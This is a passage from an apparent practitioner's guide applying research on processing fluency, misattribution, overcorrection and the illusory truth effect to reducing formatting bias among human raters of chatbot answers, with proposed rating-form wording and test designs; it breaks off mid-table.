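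*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* reports a similar failure. In two preregistered experiments with 392 people altogether, recalling few or many items changed how easy the task felt but had no detectable effect on what people liked. People who found recall easier did show stronger effects on liking, but this correlation can have other causes.

Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) goes further and argues that publication bias can account for the whole literature. Of 128 published tests, 83 per cent were significant, but the spread of their results suggests that only about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers ran were significant. When the analysis gives large studies more weight and allows for publication bias, the average effect is practically zero. This blog post was not peer reviewed, and its method assumes that small studies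 show larger effects because of selective publication. There can be better reasons, such as a more careful choice of task and participants. But the results of the two big replications are much closer to the blog's estimate than to a correlation of .25.

According to the post, ease may still matter in some kinds of judgment. Most people have a settled view of how assertive they are, and a short writing task is unlikely to shift it. Results are stronger for judgments where people have little to go by, such as how expensive a shop is or how much they would pay for a trip to England. Rating an unfamiliar technical answer is probably more like these judgments.

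Hardly any of the large studies tested an attribution, but they matter here because they test whether there was an effect for the music to remove. If recalling twelve examples does not lower self-ratings, then the pattern in the third assertiveness experiment came from either chance or some other effect of the story about the music. Yahalom and Schul (2016) give another reason for doubt. In one of their experiments, the ease-of-retrieval effect appeared when people were told to hear some background noise but not when they were told to listen to it. They conclude that neither distraction nor misattribution explains their results, and that what people regard as the background of the situation matters in itself.

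The research on moods, where the method began, has fared no better. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reported the two original experiments, which had 61 and 84 participants. People in a bad mood were less satisfied with their lives than people in a good mood, but not if they attributed the bad mood to something irrelevant. Attribution made no difference to people in a good mood. Other researchers later ran nine replications of work on mood and life satisfaction, each with 118 to 401 participants. Most found no significant effect of mood, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

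Attribution may still be worth trying for formatted answers. Repetition has a small but reliable effect on judgments of truth, so findings about ease of recall don't necessarily apply to other kinds of fluency, and the handwriting experiment was at least about marking texts. A rating team is also better placed than these experimenters to measure the bias in its own raters first and find out whether there is any for an attribution to remove. But the published experiments do not justify introducing an attribution without testing it.

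### Wording for a rating form

The following untested wording adapts these experiments' method to formatting. The form would show it beside every answer, formatted or plain, just before the question about correctness.

> How much did the layout of this answer (headings, bullets, bold text or plain paragraphs) help or hinder your reading? Headings and bullets make an answer easier to read, and a long plain paragraph makes it harder, whether or not the content is right. Some of the ease or difficulty you noticed comes from the layout. Going only by what the answer tells the user to do, is it correct?

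The opening question gives the rater a way to account for the ease, as the question about focus did. It comes first because a rater who has already decided that the answer is correct may not reconsider. The explanation mentions difficulty as well as ease, since part of the bias may be a penalty for plain text. It appears beside every answer because showing it only beside bulleted answers could teach raters to distrust them. The wording is "some of the ease" because clear sentences and a sensible order of steps also make an answer easy to read, and raters should not discount those along with the bullets.

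For judgments of usefulness, where layout can deserve credit, the team would have to change the last question and probably drop the explanation.

To test the wording, the team can give it to a random half of the raters. The other half should also answer a question before they judge correctness, but one unrelated to ease of reading, such as how friendly the answer sounds. This copies the comparison between focus and liking. If both questions reduce the bias equally, the pause before scoring is probably the reason, and any short question could give the same benefit.

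The test needs far more data than the experiments that inspired it. Suppose the bias score is 0.38 with the question about friendliness and 0.26 with the new wording, and raters call one pair in ten a tie. The team would need about 860 matched pairs in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few raters supply most of the choices. The answers to the layout question are also worth keeping. If raters say the bullets helped them but still judge the two versions equally correct, they have probably done what the wording asks. If they say the layout made no difference but keep preferring the bulleted version, they have not accepted the explanation, and repeating it is unlikely to help.

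## Overcorrection and reversed effects

A rater who accepts that bullets make an answer easier to read may overcorrect and start marking bulleted answers down. If this rater now thinks the plain descaling answer is more correct than the bulleted one, a bias against bullets has replaced the bias towards them. Psychologists have reported such overcorrection in judgments of memory, of how common a name is, and of how good an essay is. In most of these experiments, the participants corrected without being told to. They noticed an obvious source of ease or difficulty and apparently allowed too much for it.

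### A word shown just before the test

The best-known reversal comes from experiments that Jacoby and Whitehouse published in 1989. People studied a list of words and later judged whether each test word had been on it. Just before each test word, another word (the prime) appeared on the screen. When the two words matched, the test word was easier to read. If the prime appeared so briefly that people seemed not to notice it, they said more of the matching words had been on the list, including words they had never studied. If it stayed long enough for them to notice, they said fewer of the matching words had been on the list. Presumably, people attributed the ease to the prime if they had noticed it, and otherwise to having studied the word.

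Bernstein and Welch (1991), in *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, replicated the pattern in both directions. Gallo, Perlmutter and colleagues (2008), in *Distinctive encoding reduces the Jacoby-Whitehouse illusion*, also found the effect of brief primes, though it was weaker for words that people had studied with a picture. But Bernstein and Welch doubted the explanation. Their participants could tell far more often than chance whether even a brief prime matched the test word, so they must have seen it. Perhaps a longer prime merges with the test word into a single group, in which case discounting may explain less of the reversal than it seems to.

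The question people have to answer matters, and raters judge correctness rather than try to remember a list. In *Making Sense of Memory*, Daniel Bernstein (2005) showed students a trivia question such as "fastest animal" and then a possible answer such as "cheetah". Either before or after the question, he also flashed a prime for a fifth of a second, which was either the answer itself or an unrelated word. He told the students that the prime and the answer would sometimes match.

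Seventy-two students judged whether the answer to a question had been on a list they had studied. When the prime came right before the answer, they overcorrected. They recognised 69 per cent of the correct answers they had studied when the prime matched, compared with 75 per cent when it was unrelated. They also wrongly recognised 13 per cent of the correct answers they had not studied when the prime matched, compared with 16 per cent when it was unrelated. When the question came between the prime and the answer, the prime made no difference. This is another reason to put a note about layout close to the judgment.

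Another 32 students judged whether the answer was true, and they did not overcorrect. They accepted about 33 per cent of the wrong answers after a matching prime and about 27 per cent after an unrelated one, even though the source of the ease was just as obvious. Daniel Bernstein suggests that recognising a word depends on working out where its familiarity comes from, whereas believing a statement does not. Some students may also have taken the flashed word as a hint. Still, this experiment is the closest to rating correctness, and its result suggests that raters who know about the effect of bullet points may well correct too little rather than too much.

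### Famous surnames and faint print

People sometimes discount ease of recall without being prompted. In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, Daniel Oppenheimer (2004) asked people to estimate how common various surnames are. They tended to rate famous names like Clinton as less common than names like Callaway, which had no famous bearer, even though names that come to mind easily normally seem more common. They seem to have attributed the ease to fame and then overcorrected for it. In a second experiment, participants also discounted how easily their own surname came to mind. A third experiment used people's initials in a task about how often letters occur, and merely reminding participants of another possible cause of the ease was enough to make them discount it.

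People may underestimate how common their own surnames are because they want to be different, without any discounting. *You think your first name is rarer than other people do* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that people underestimated how common the names were in both surname experiments. It also describes a study by John Kulig, in which 247 students rated their own first names as rarer than other students did. Kulig thinks that people like to be different, and students with rarer names did tend to be happier with them. This motive can't explain the result for famous names, although a name so closely tied to one person may seem rare for that reason alone.

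Oppenheimer's experiment with faint print, published in 2006, is much closer to formatting. Twenty-seven Stanford students read an essay from an application for graduate study in English. Some read a normal printout, and others read one from a printer low on toner, which made the text pale and streaky. Those with the faint copy rated the writer's intelligence at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for those with the normal copy. They were also more inclined to admit the applicant, averaging 2.0 on a scale from −7 to 7, against −1.8.

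In a companion experiment with 51 students, a hard-to-read font had the opposite effect. Readers rated the essay's writer at 4.04, compared with 4.50 for the same essay in Times New Roman. Oppenheimer's explanation is that anyone who has used a printer recognises low toner at once and blames it for the difficulty, but does not notice a font as readily.

Each group had only 13 or 14 readers, so the size of the toner effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the one-point difference in intelligence ratings runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. The font experiment also complicates the explanation. Oppenheimer interviewed five of its readers afterwards, and they knew that the experimenter had chosen the font. If the others knew this too, they could have blamed the font for the difficulty of reading, but they still marked the writer down. People may be able to name the source when asked but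 not think of it while they read.

Oppenheimer and Frank (2007) repeated the contrast between toner and font in a larger study, *A rose in any other font would not smell as sweet*. They had 164 students rate, on a nine-point scale, how typical items were of their category, such as a robin of birds. The average rating was higher in faint print (6.27) than in normal print (6.12). In a separate experiment with 71 students, a hard-to-read font lowered the average from 6.26 to 6.11.

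Oppenheimer and Frank call their effects quite small, and the evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. They report t(59) = 2.00 for both experiments with p-values of about .01, but a t of that size corresponds to a p-value of about .05. Their test also compared the averages of the 60 items instead of the averages of the students, so if the group with faint print happened to contain more generous raters, nearly every item would have scored higher. They later confirmed the effect of the font by having the same 39 people rate the items in both fonts a week apart, but they did not do this for the faint print.

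The evidence for overcorrection is therefore a solid but disputed finding about recognition and some small or fragile findings about other judgments. A team has good reason to look for overcorrection, but not to assume that every correction will cause it.

### Two ways to go too far

One explanation is that people discount relevant ease along with irrelevant ease. Oppenheimer and Frank point out that people tend to prefer a single cause for an event to several. Suppose a rater experiences five units of ease with the bulleted descaling answer, three from its clear sentences and two from its bullets, and three units with the plain one. A rater who subtracts two units for the bullets has three left for each answer, so they tie. A rater who attributes all five units to the bullets has zero left for the bulleted answer and three for the plain one. The plain answer then seems better, although the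 rater has made no calculation about bias.

The other explanation is that people do make something like a calculation. They have a naive theory, an everyday belief about how a source affects their judgment, and they adjust the judgment by as much as they think it has shifted. A rater who believes that bullets added ten marks to the score takes ten marks off. If the bullets added only four, the bulleted answer ends up six marks too low.

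A team could test these explanations on its own matched pairs, because they lead to different predictions. If raters attribute all the ease of reading to the bullets, the clearest answers should lose the most, because they have the most ease that comes from good writing. If raters subtract a set amount for bullets, a clumsily worded bulleted answer should lose about as much as a clear one. In the first case, the team should remind raters that good sentences also make an answer easy to read. In the second, it should give them a better idea of how much the bullets matter.

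### What an accurate correction requires

In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct a judgment for an unwanted influence, people must be aware of the influence, be motivated to correct for it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their response. A rater who is unaware of the influence of bullet points, or doesn't care about it, won't correct for it. One who misjudges its size corrects too much or too little, and one who gets the direction wrong makes the bias worse.

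The size of a bias is the hardest thing for a rater to know. A rater can see that an answer has bullets, but cannot observe what mark they would have given the same answer without them. Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier research, in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, found that making people aware of a bias eliminated it in some studies but led to too small an adjustment in others, as one would expect if people were guessing.

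Even a rater who knows the size of the bias may be unable to correct for it. From four studies on the ease of recalling examples, Menon and Raghubir (2003) concluded that people use this ease in judgments without intention, effort or awareness. The ease continued to affect judgments after the experimenters had discredited it as a source of information. On this view, the feeling of ease affects judgments whenever it is present, whatever else the person deliberately considers.

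Oppenheimer also mentions unpublished work with Benoît Monin in which people under time pressure discounted only very noticeable sources, while people motivated to think carefully discounted much less noticeable ones. The same note on a rating form could therefore make a careful rater overcorrect and have no effect on a rushed one.

Research on the direction of correction grew out of work on how context affects judgment. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) distinguish assimilation, in which a judgment moves towards what the person was just thinking about, from contrast, in which it moves away. For example, people who have just recalled particular events in their lives tend to judge their happiness by those events. Many researchers regarded assimilation as the natural effect and contrast as the result of trying to correct for it. If that were always so, correction would always move judgments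 away from the context.

Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, challenged this assumption by studying how people correct for a context that initially produces contrast. Wegener and Petty developed the idea further in *The Flexible Correction Model*. According to this model, people adjust their judgments against the bias they believe they have, by the amount they believe it has affected them. Whether this improves their judgment depends on how accurate that belief is, and people can correct for a bias they don't have.

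A rating team therefore has reason to ask each rater, before writing an instruction, whether bullets make them more or less generous and by how many marks. The team can then compare the reply with that rater's actual bias score. A rater who finds bullets choppy and irritating may believe that they have been unfair to the bulleted descaling answer. If the team tells this rater only that layout can affect judgment, the rater may add marks to an answer whose score the bullets had already inflated. Another rater may have had no preference but take marks off after hearing that everyone favours bullets.

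### Why a fixed deduction fails

Suppose raters mark answers for correctness out of 100. They believe bullets raise a mark by about ten, so they take ten marks off every bulleted answer. Suppose also that the content of each answer deserves 60, and that bullets raise the mark more when the answer is long and would be hard to follow as a paragraph.

| Answer | Plain version | Bulleted version, no correction | Bulleted version, ten marks off | Remaining bias |
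|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short sentences | 60 | 64 | 54 | −6 |
| The six descaling steps | 60 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| A long repair guide | 60 | 76 | 66 | +6 |

The deduction is right only for the descaling answer. It overcorrects the weak bias in the short answer and undercorrects the strong bias in the repair guide. But the average bias falls from ten marks to zero, so a manager who looks only at the average would conclude that the correction worked perfectly.

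Differences between raters cause the same problem. If one rater adds two marks to an answer for using bullets and another adds eighteen, deducting ten marks from both leaves the first with a bias of −8 and the second with a bias of +8. So even when the team has measured the average bias precisely, it should avoid telling raters how many marks to deduct, and instead ask them to judge what the answer tells the user to do.

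### When ease itself becomes a bad sign

Raters can also come to prefer the harder version without correcting for anything. In Unkelbach's learning experiments, participants received feedback that easily read statements were mostly false. They then used ease of reading as evidence that a statement was false, rather than discounting it.

Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, tried to separate the feeling of ease from how people interpret it. They used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that estimates from people's answers how often each of several hidden mental steps occurred. One step was remembering a statement, which people control, and another was the increase in ease that comes with repetition. They concluded that this increase is automatic but that its interpretation is not. In their first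 experiment, people took ease as a sign of truth, as they usually do. In the second, people changed their interpretation to match the actual relationship between ease and truth. Raters who have learned from feedback to distrust bullets probably still find a bulleted answer easier to read, and mark it down because of that ease.

The question raters are asked can change how they interpret fluency, even without any training. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach reported in 2020 that repeated statements seem truer when people judge their truth, but also seem more likely to have been used as fake news when people judge that instead. If a rating form asks whether an answer sounds polished but hides a mistake, raters may become suspicious of a bulleted list because it is easy to read.

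The team can tell a learned reversal from overcorrection by using pairs that don't differ in layout. Both versions are plain paragraphs with the same content, but one is written clearly and the other clumsily. Raters who have only overcorrected for bullets have no reason to think the clumsy version is more correct. Raters who do think so have probably started to treat ease of reading as a sign of error.

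The opposite result is harder to interpret, because people sometimes confine such a lesson to the source they learned it from, as in Silva and colleagues' experiment. Vogel and colleagues mention that Olds and Westerman found a similar result for memory. A rater could therefore have learned from unbalanced feedback to distrust bullets and still appreciate a clear sentence. The team should check whether the feedback examples were balanced and, if they were not, let raters practise again on a balanced set. Rewording the note about layout won't undo what they learned from the examples.

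### Plain answers that start to win

A rating manager would first notice overcorrection in the matched pairs, where plain versions begin to win more often than formatted ones. Suppose that after the correction, raters choose the formatted version in 70 of 200 pairs and the plain version in 110, with 20 ties. The bias score is −0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.33 to −0.07, so the preference for plain versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

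The overall score can hide the problem if raters make a fixed deduction for formatting. Suppose raters compare 200 pairs of short answers, choosing the formatted version 64 times and the plain one 116 times, with 20 ties. For 200 pairs of long answers, the counts are reversed. The bias score is −0.26 for short answers and +0.26 for long ones, and neither interval comes near zero. Over all 400 pairs, however, the score is zero, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the bias appears to have gone. The team should choose a few such splits before the test, for instance by length and by subject, because if it tries enough of them, some will look alarming by chance.

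Raters' written comments can help explain a negative score. Someone who writes "too many bullets" under a question about correctness is openly penalising the layout. Someone who writes "seems slick" may have come to treat fluent writing as a sign of error. Scores from before the correction also help, because a rater who always disliked bullets hasn't overcorrected and may only need a reminder that the question is about correctness.

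If most raters favor the plain versions for most kinds of answer, the team should tone down the instruction and test the new wording on fresh pairs. It should not tell raters to score bullets more generously, because they would then have to guess how large a second adjustment to make on top of the first. If only a few raters overcorrect, it is better to review some matched pairs with them than to change the form for everyone. The team should also record which wording was used for each score. A reward model trained on the overcorrected scores could learn to avoid bullets, and the chatbot would then give users the descaling steps in one long paragraph.

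## Warning raters about the bias

Telling raters where the ease of reading comes from leaves them to decide what to do about it. A team can also warn them that their judgment is at risk. With the descaling answer, the team could warn raters about the bias ("People tend to think bulleted answers are more correct than they are, so please resist this") or about errors ("Some of these answers contain mistakes"). Psychologists have tested both kinds of warning against the illusory truth effect. Warnings about the bias reduced the effect even when people got them just before judging the statements, but warnings about errors helped only if people got them before first reading the statements.

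### Warnings about the bias

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, explained the illusory truth effect to half of their participants and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, participants sorted trivia statements by topic and returned a week later to rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. Just before the ratings, the experimenters told the warned group to consider whether each statement had already appeared in the experiment. Repetition affected this group's ratings less than half as much as the other group's, but the difference was not significant, possibly because the sample was too small.

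The second experiment had many more participants and no week-long delay. Nadarevic and Aßfalg also added questions to check that people had understood the warning, and reminded them of it. This time the warning significantly reduced the effect, again to less than half its size, but did not eliminate it. Because so much changed between the experiments, we can't tell how much the questions and reminders contributed. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no sign that warned participants had overcorrected, which is reassuring after the reversals with faint print and famous names.

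Calio's dissertation on the illusory truth effect, *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (2019), reports a similar experiment that he ran with Nadarevic and Jochen Musch. On a university campus in Düsseldorf, 167 people sorted statements by topic and then classified old and new statements as true or false. Half received a warning just before this second task. The effect of repetition was 0.57 standard deviations without the warning and 0.27 with it, so it was again about half as large but still detectable. Nadarevic and Aßfalg had wondered whether their participants hadn't tried hard enough, but the effect persisted in Calio's experiment even though he offered cash prizes for accuracy.

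To find out what the warning had changed, Calio used a multinomial model like the one that Unkelbach and Stahl used to separate ease from its interpretation. The model assumes that a person who reads a repeated statement calls it true because of its ease with probability *f*. Otherwise the person knows the right answer with probability *k*. Someone who has neither ease nor knowledge to go on guesses "true" with probability *g*. New statements have no ease from repetition, so *f* drops out. For false statements, this gives

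P("true" | new) = (1 − k)g

P("true" | repeated) = f + (1 − f)(1 − k)g

Suppose *f* is 0.2, *k* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. People then accept 40 per cent of the new false statements and 52 per cent of the repeated ones. A warning that halves *f* lowers acceptance of the repeated statements to 46 per cent and doesn't affect acceptance of the new ones. A warning that only makes people more willing to answer "false" lowers *g* instead. If *g* falls to 0.375, people accept 30 per cent of the new false statements and 44 per cent of the repeated ones. They are more sceptical, but repetition still influences them as much as it did before the warning.

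In Calio's data, the warning significantly lowered *f* and had no significant effect on *k* or *g*. People relied less on whatever made repeated statements seem true, rather than just becoming more suspicious or consulting their knowledge more often. A rating team would want a warning about bullet points to work the same way, lowering the bias score without changing how raters judge plain answers.

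The warning reduced the effect of repetition most for false statements that were fairly easy to recognise as false, and hardly at all for difficult false ones. Calio reports this pattern without a separate test, so it may be due to chance. It would make sense, though, since people who stop relying on ease of processing need something else to rely on.

Calio reviews warnings against other biases, which have had mixed results. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff explained it to participants, advised them on how to reduce it and asked them to avoid it, but the bias did not change. Later attempts by other researchers also failed. Warnings have worked better against the misinformation effect, in which misleading details that people hear after an event distort their memory of it. In Blank and Launay's (2014)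 meta-analysis of 25 studies, warnings given after the misleading details cut the effect to less than half. The effect disappeared in the studies that also explained why and how the experimenters had misled people. People also often keep relying on a retracted claim, and *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed explanation of this tendency reduced it but did not eliminate it.

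The difference may lie in what people can do with the warning. People who have heard misleading details can try to set them aside and recall the event itself, but those who know how an event turned out can't recover their earlier ignorance, however clearly they understand the bias. The rater of the descaling answer is probably somewhere in between, because they can't undo having seen the bullets but can check each step against what they know about coffee machines.

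### Warnings that some statements are false

Researchers often warn participants that some trivia statements are false, because half of them are. The warning doesn't mention any bias, and the researchers don't regard it as a correction. In *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) suspected that this warning had been shrinking the illusory truth effect in many published studies, and they ran three experiments to test this.

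In the first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. The experimenters warned roughly half of the students that half the claims were false, and told the others nothing about truth. Three to six days later, everyone judged the same 36 claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale, this time without any warning. The effect of repetition was 1.31 standard deviations for the students who had not been warned and 0.70 for those who had.

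The second experiment, with 282 online workers, had a delay of only twenty minutes and added a group that received the warning just before the test. In the third, with 404 online workers, everyone received the warning before the test, and half also received it before they first read the claims. The table gives the percentage of repeated claims that people judged to be true. In every group, people judged between 46 and 53 per cent of the new claims to be true.

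| Experiment | Delay before the test | No warning | Warning only before the test | Warning before first reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 6 days | 70 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 78 | 80 | 65 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | – | 76 | 61 |

An early warning cut the effect by about half or more in each experiment. A warning that came only before the test made no detectable difference. When Jalbert and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations with an early warning, 1.55 with only a late one and 1.42 with none. In the third experiment, it made no difference whether participants were warned that "some" or "half" of the claims were false.

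Jalbert and colleagues attribute the early warning's success to a change in how people read. People normally assume that others are telling the truth unless something suggests otherwise. Someone who expects falsehoods and reads that a triathlon starts with cycling may stop to think of swimming or running. These alternatives come to mind again when the claim reappears and make it less convincing. A late warning can't change how people first read the claim. It also tells them little new, because anyone asked to judge whether claims are true can work out that some are false.

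This last point probably explains why a late warning about the bias worked for Nadarevic and Aßfalg, while a late warning about errors did not work here. Asking whether a claim is true implies that it might be false, but not that repetition will make it seem truer.

The early warning lowered people's belief in true and false repeated claims by about the same amount, and they could tell the two apart no better than people who did not get it. In one comparison in the third experiment, they were slightly worse. Experimenters choose repeated and new claims that are equally likely to be true, so a smaller gap in belief between them is a real reduction in bias. But a team should not expect raters to find more errors in the descaling answer just because they were told that errors exist.

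Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, replicated the main result online. A warning that half of the statements were false lowered the credibility of repeated statements but not new ones. In two further experiments, they placed the unfamiliar statements among others that were either obviously true or obviously false. People found the unfamiliar statements, both repeated and new, more credible among obviously true ones, with or without a warning.

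The answers around an item can change how strictly raters judge it. If the team adds a batch of absurdly wrong answers to the queue when it introduces the warning, raters may mark everything down, and the team could mistake this for an effect of the warning.

### Why the meta-analysis found no effect

The 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, which covers 182 studies and is much larger than any of these experiments, found no significant effect of warnings about errors. The average effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The average was 0.34 when people were warned before first reading the statements and 0.44 when they were not. It was 0.38 when people were warned before the test and 0.37 when they were not. Neither difference was significant after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the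 studies (t < 1 for both).

The result for late warnings agrees with that of Jalbert and colleagues. The result for early warnings is in the same direction as theirs, but the gap is far smaller. If we treat the two sets of effects as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the gap between 0.34 and 0.44 runs from −0.05 to 0.25, whereas the gap in the pooled experiments was 0.74. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the gap is smaller.

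Some of the conflict may come from how Ye and colleagues classified the studies. Some studies told people to rate each statement's truth during the first reading. Ye and colleagues did not count this instruction as a warning, although it also tells people to expect falsehoods. The effect of repetition averaged 0.10 in studies with that instruction, compared with 0.47 where people just read or listened. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning adds little when people are already judging truth. Their analysis accounted for the task, but they had too few studies of each type to test whether warnings work with only some tasks. All the participants in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments just read the claims, so a warning could make more difference.

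The group of studies with warnings also included studies that gave people cues about individual statements, and some of those cues marked statements as true. The effect of repetition averaged 0.70 for statements marked as true, so including them could have hidden some of the benefit of a warning.

Many papers do not report their instructions in enough detail to show whether they included a warning. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that coding all of these studies as having no warning could misclassify them, and that early and late warnings needed separate analyses. In the published version, Ye and colleagues separated the two and recorded unclear cases as missing. Early-warning status was missing for 162 of the 366 effects and late-warning status for 259, and they filled these gaps with statistical estimates. The studies also differed in many other ways, whereas Jalbert and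 colleagues randomly assigned people to warnings and changed nothing else.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who would otherwise read without questioning anything. The meta-analysis is a useful caution for people who do question what they read, as raters mostly do because checking answers is their job. The meta-analysis has little bearing on warnings about the bias, though, since Ye and colleagues excluded interventions meant to reduce the effect.

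Information about particular statements had a much stronger effect than a general warning. When people were told at the end of the first phase which statements were false, they later judged those statements less true than new ones, by 1.12 standard deviations on average. They also judged statements with doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that", less true than new ones, by 0.57 standard deviations. Simple labels marking statements as false had no reliable effect. These figures each come from only five to seven effects, so they are rough.

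Such corrections can also wear off. Calio describes a 1996 experiment by Brown and Nix, who told people which statements were false. A week later, people judged the repeated false statements less true than new false ones, but after a month the usual effect of repetition had returned. A rating team can give this kind of information only for practice answers, because it needs the raters to find the wrong steps in the others.

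Ye and colleagues also found a smaller effect for statements that looked like social media headlines (0.17) than for plain ones (0.41). They suggest that the headline format may itself make readers more cautious. If so, a layout can act as a warning, and a rater who has seen many polished but faulty answers may have started to treat bullets as one.

### A warning about style

Raters can see an answer's bullets while they score it, but the warned group in Nadarevic and Aßfalg's first experiment had to remember whether they had read each statement a week earlier.

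An experiment on rhyme comes closer to this situation. Calio describes how McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) showed some people unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and showed others versions with the same meaning that did not rhyme, such as one ending in "alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming sayings more accurate, presumably because they were easier to process. But people who were told to judge only what the saying claimed, and not to be influenced by its poetic quality, rated the two versions similarly.

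The rhyming and plain sayings are very nearly matched pairs. A similar instruction for raters is easy to write: "Judge what the answer tells the user to do, and don't be influenced by its layout." It names the feature to ignore and what to judge instead. The original instruction did not have to explain processing fluency or describe the experiment.

One experiment can't establish that such instructions generally remove the effect of style. People may also be quite willing to disregard a rhyme when they judge accuracy, but find it harder to disregard bullets, which really do make steps easier to follow. Still, research cited by Jalbert and colleagues gives some independent reason for optimism. In that research, reminding people to be accurate reduced the influence of perceptual ease, such as that from colour contrast, more than it reduced the influence of repetition. If the same holds for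 warnings, they could reduce the effect of layout by more than the half seen in the repetition studies. A team can test this with its own matched pairs.

### When to warn raters

Raters score an answer as soon as they have read it, so a warning "before first reading" has to come before the answer appears. Putting it beneath the answer, next to the scoring buttons, would repeat the late timing that failed for warnings about errors. The team should also show the question about correctness before the answer. Otherwise, the rater may read the descaling steps as a helpful explanation before learning that the task is to find out whether they work.

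A warning about the bias can still have some effect if it comes later, since participants in both the Düsseldorf experiments and Nadarevic and Aßfalg's experiments received it after reading the repeated statements. But waiting has no advantage, because raters warned at the start can use the warning for the whole session. A short reminder beside each answer helps those who forget it.

The students received the warning minutes before they read the claims, and it affected how they judged those same claims three to six days later. Nobody tested whether it would have protected them against different claims that they first read on the third day, so the result doesn't show that a warning keeps people alert for that long. A team should therefore repeat its warning at the start of every session instead of relying on last week's training.

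Calio's other experiments suggest that a short test may not identify the most biased raters, which would make it hard to warn only them. He measured each person's illusory truth effect on two occasions. In the first of these experiments, 64 per cent of people rated repeated statements as truer in one session and 63 per cent did in the other. But people who showed a strong effect in the first session were hardly more likely to show one in the second (r = .04). A second experiment, with 116 students, produced a correlation of .12. Either susceptibility varies from one occasion to the next or a single session measures it poorly.

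Bias scores for individual raters may have the same problem, especially if each score is based on only twenty or thirty matched pairs. It is safer to warn everyone, and to treat a preference as a rater's personal habit only after it appears in several of their batches.

### What to tell them

If the team has measured the direction of the bias, the warning should include it. Raters who aren't told the direction have to guess it, and those who guess wrong will make the bias worse. If the team hasn't measured the bias, the warning should leave the direction out and ask raters to judge only the content, as McGlone and Tofighbakhsh did.

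A warning is also more useful if raters can act on it. Raters told to "beware of formatting bias" have to watch for a feeling they may not notice. Telling them to "judge what the answer tells the user to do" directs them to the rinsing and descaling steps. The team can check that raters have understood by giving them a practice pair, as Nadarevic and Aßfalg did with their control questions. Raters who think the warning means that bulleted answers are usually wrong will mark the bulleted version down, and the team can correct them before the real ratings begin.

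The following untested wording would appear before the answer, together with the question about correctness.

> Some of the answers you will see are correct and some contain errors. In our tests, raters tended to judge answers with headings and bullets as more correct than plain answers with the same content. Please try not to let the layout influence you in either direction. Judge only whether the answer gives the user correct instructions.

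The opening sentence mentions correct answers as well as faulty ones so that raters don't think their job is to reject answers. The second sentence gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the team should include it only if it is true of its own raters. The phrase "in either direction" is meant to discourage overcorrection.

To test this wording fairly, the team would show it to a random half of the raters and show the others only the question about correctness, in the same position. The team would need about 350 matched pairs in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming that the wording halves a bias score of 0.38, as one might hope from the repetition studies, and that raters call one pair in ten a tie.

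The plain answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong are especially important in this test because they can show whether the warning makes raters too suspicious. If warned raters reject more of the correct ones, the sentence about errors is probably the cause, and the team should try removing it first. That sentence is the less promising part of the wording anyway, since raters just asked about correctness already know that an answer can be wrong.

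## Asking raters to check accuracy, and paying them for it

Unlike a warning to be careful, an accuracy task gives raters something to do. The rater of the descaling answer might have to mark each of the six steps right or wrong. The instruction doesn't need to mention bullets, so raters have no reason to guess how much bullets have swayed them. Psychologists have tested whether such tasks reduce the illusory truth effect. The results were good when people knew enough to judge the statements and mixed when they didn't. Paying people for correct answers made almost no difference.

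### Judging truth at the first reading

In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had people read a mix of true and false statements, including the false statement "The fastest land animal is the leopard". One group rated how interesting each statement was, and the other rated how true it was. Both groups then rated the truth of the same statements and some new ones. Everyone had read at the start that some statements were false, so any benefit from rating truth first would be beyond that of a warning.

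The first experiment, with 103 online workers, used falsehoods that many people should recognise. People who had first rated how interesting the statements were gave repeated falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.85 on a six-point scale, and new ones 2.69. People who had first rated how true the statements were gave repeated falsehoods 2.69 and new ones 2.74, a difference that was not significant. But rating truth took 5.6 seconds per statement and rating interest took 4.1, so the extra time alone might have helped. Rating truth first might also have made people suspicious of every statement.

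To test these possibilities, Brashier and colleagues added obscure falsehoods, such as that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. (It was Arthur.) Extra time or general suspicion should help with these too. In the second experiment, with 99 students, rating truth first removed the effect for well-known facts and cut it from 12 to 5 percentage points for obscure ones. The benefit did not depend significantly on knowledge.

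The third and fourth experiments, with 68 and 89 students, ended with multiple-choice questions testing what each student knew. The table gives the average rating of repeated falsehoods minus the average rating of new ones.

| Experiment | First task | Student knew the fact | Student did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (test at once) | Rate interest | 0.29 | 0.14 |
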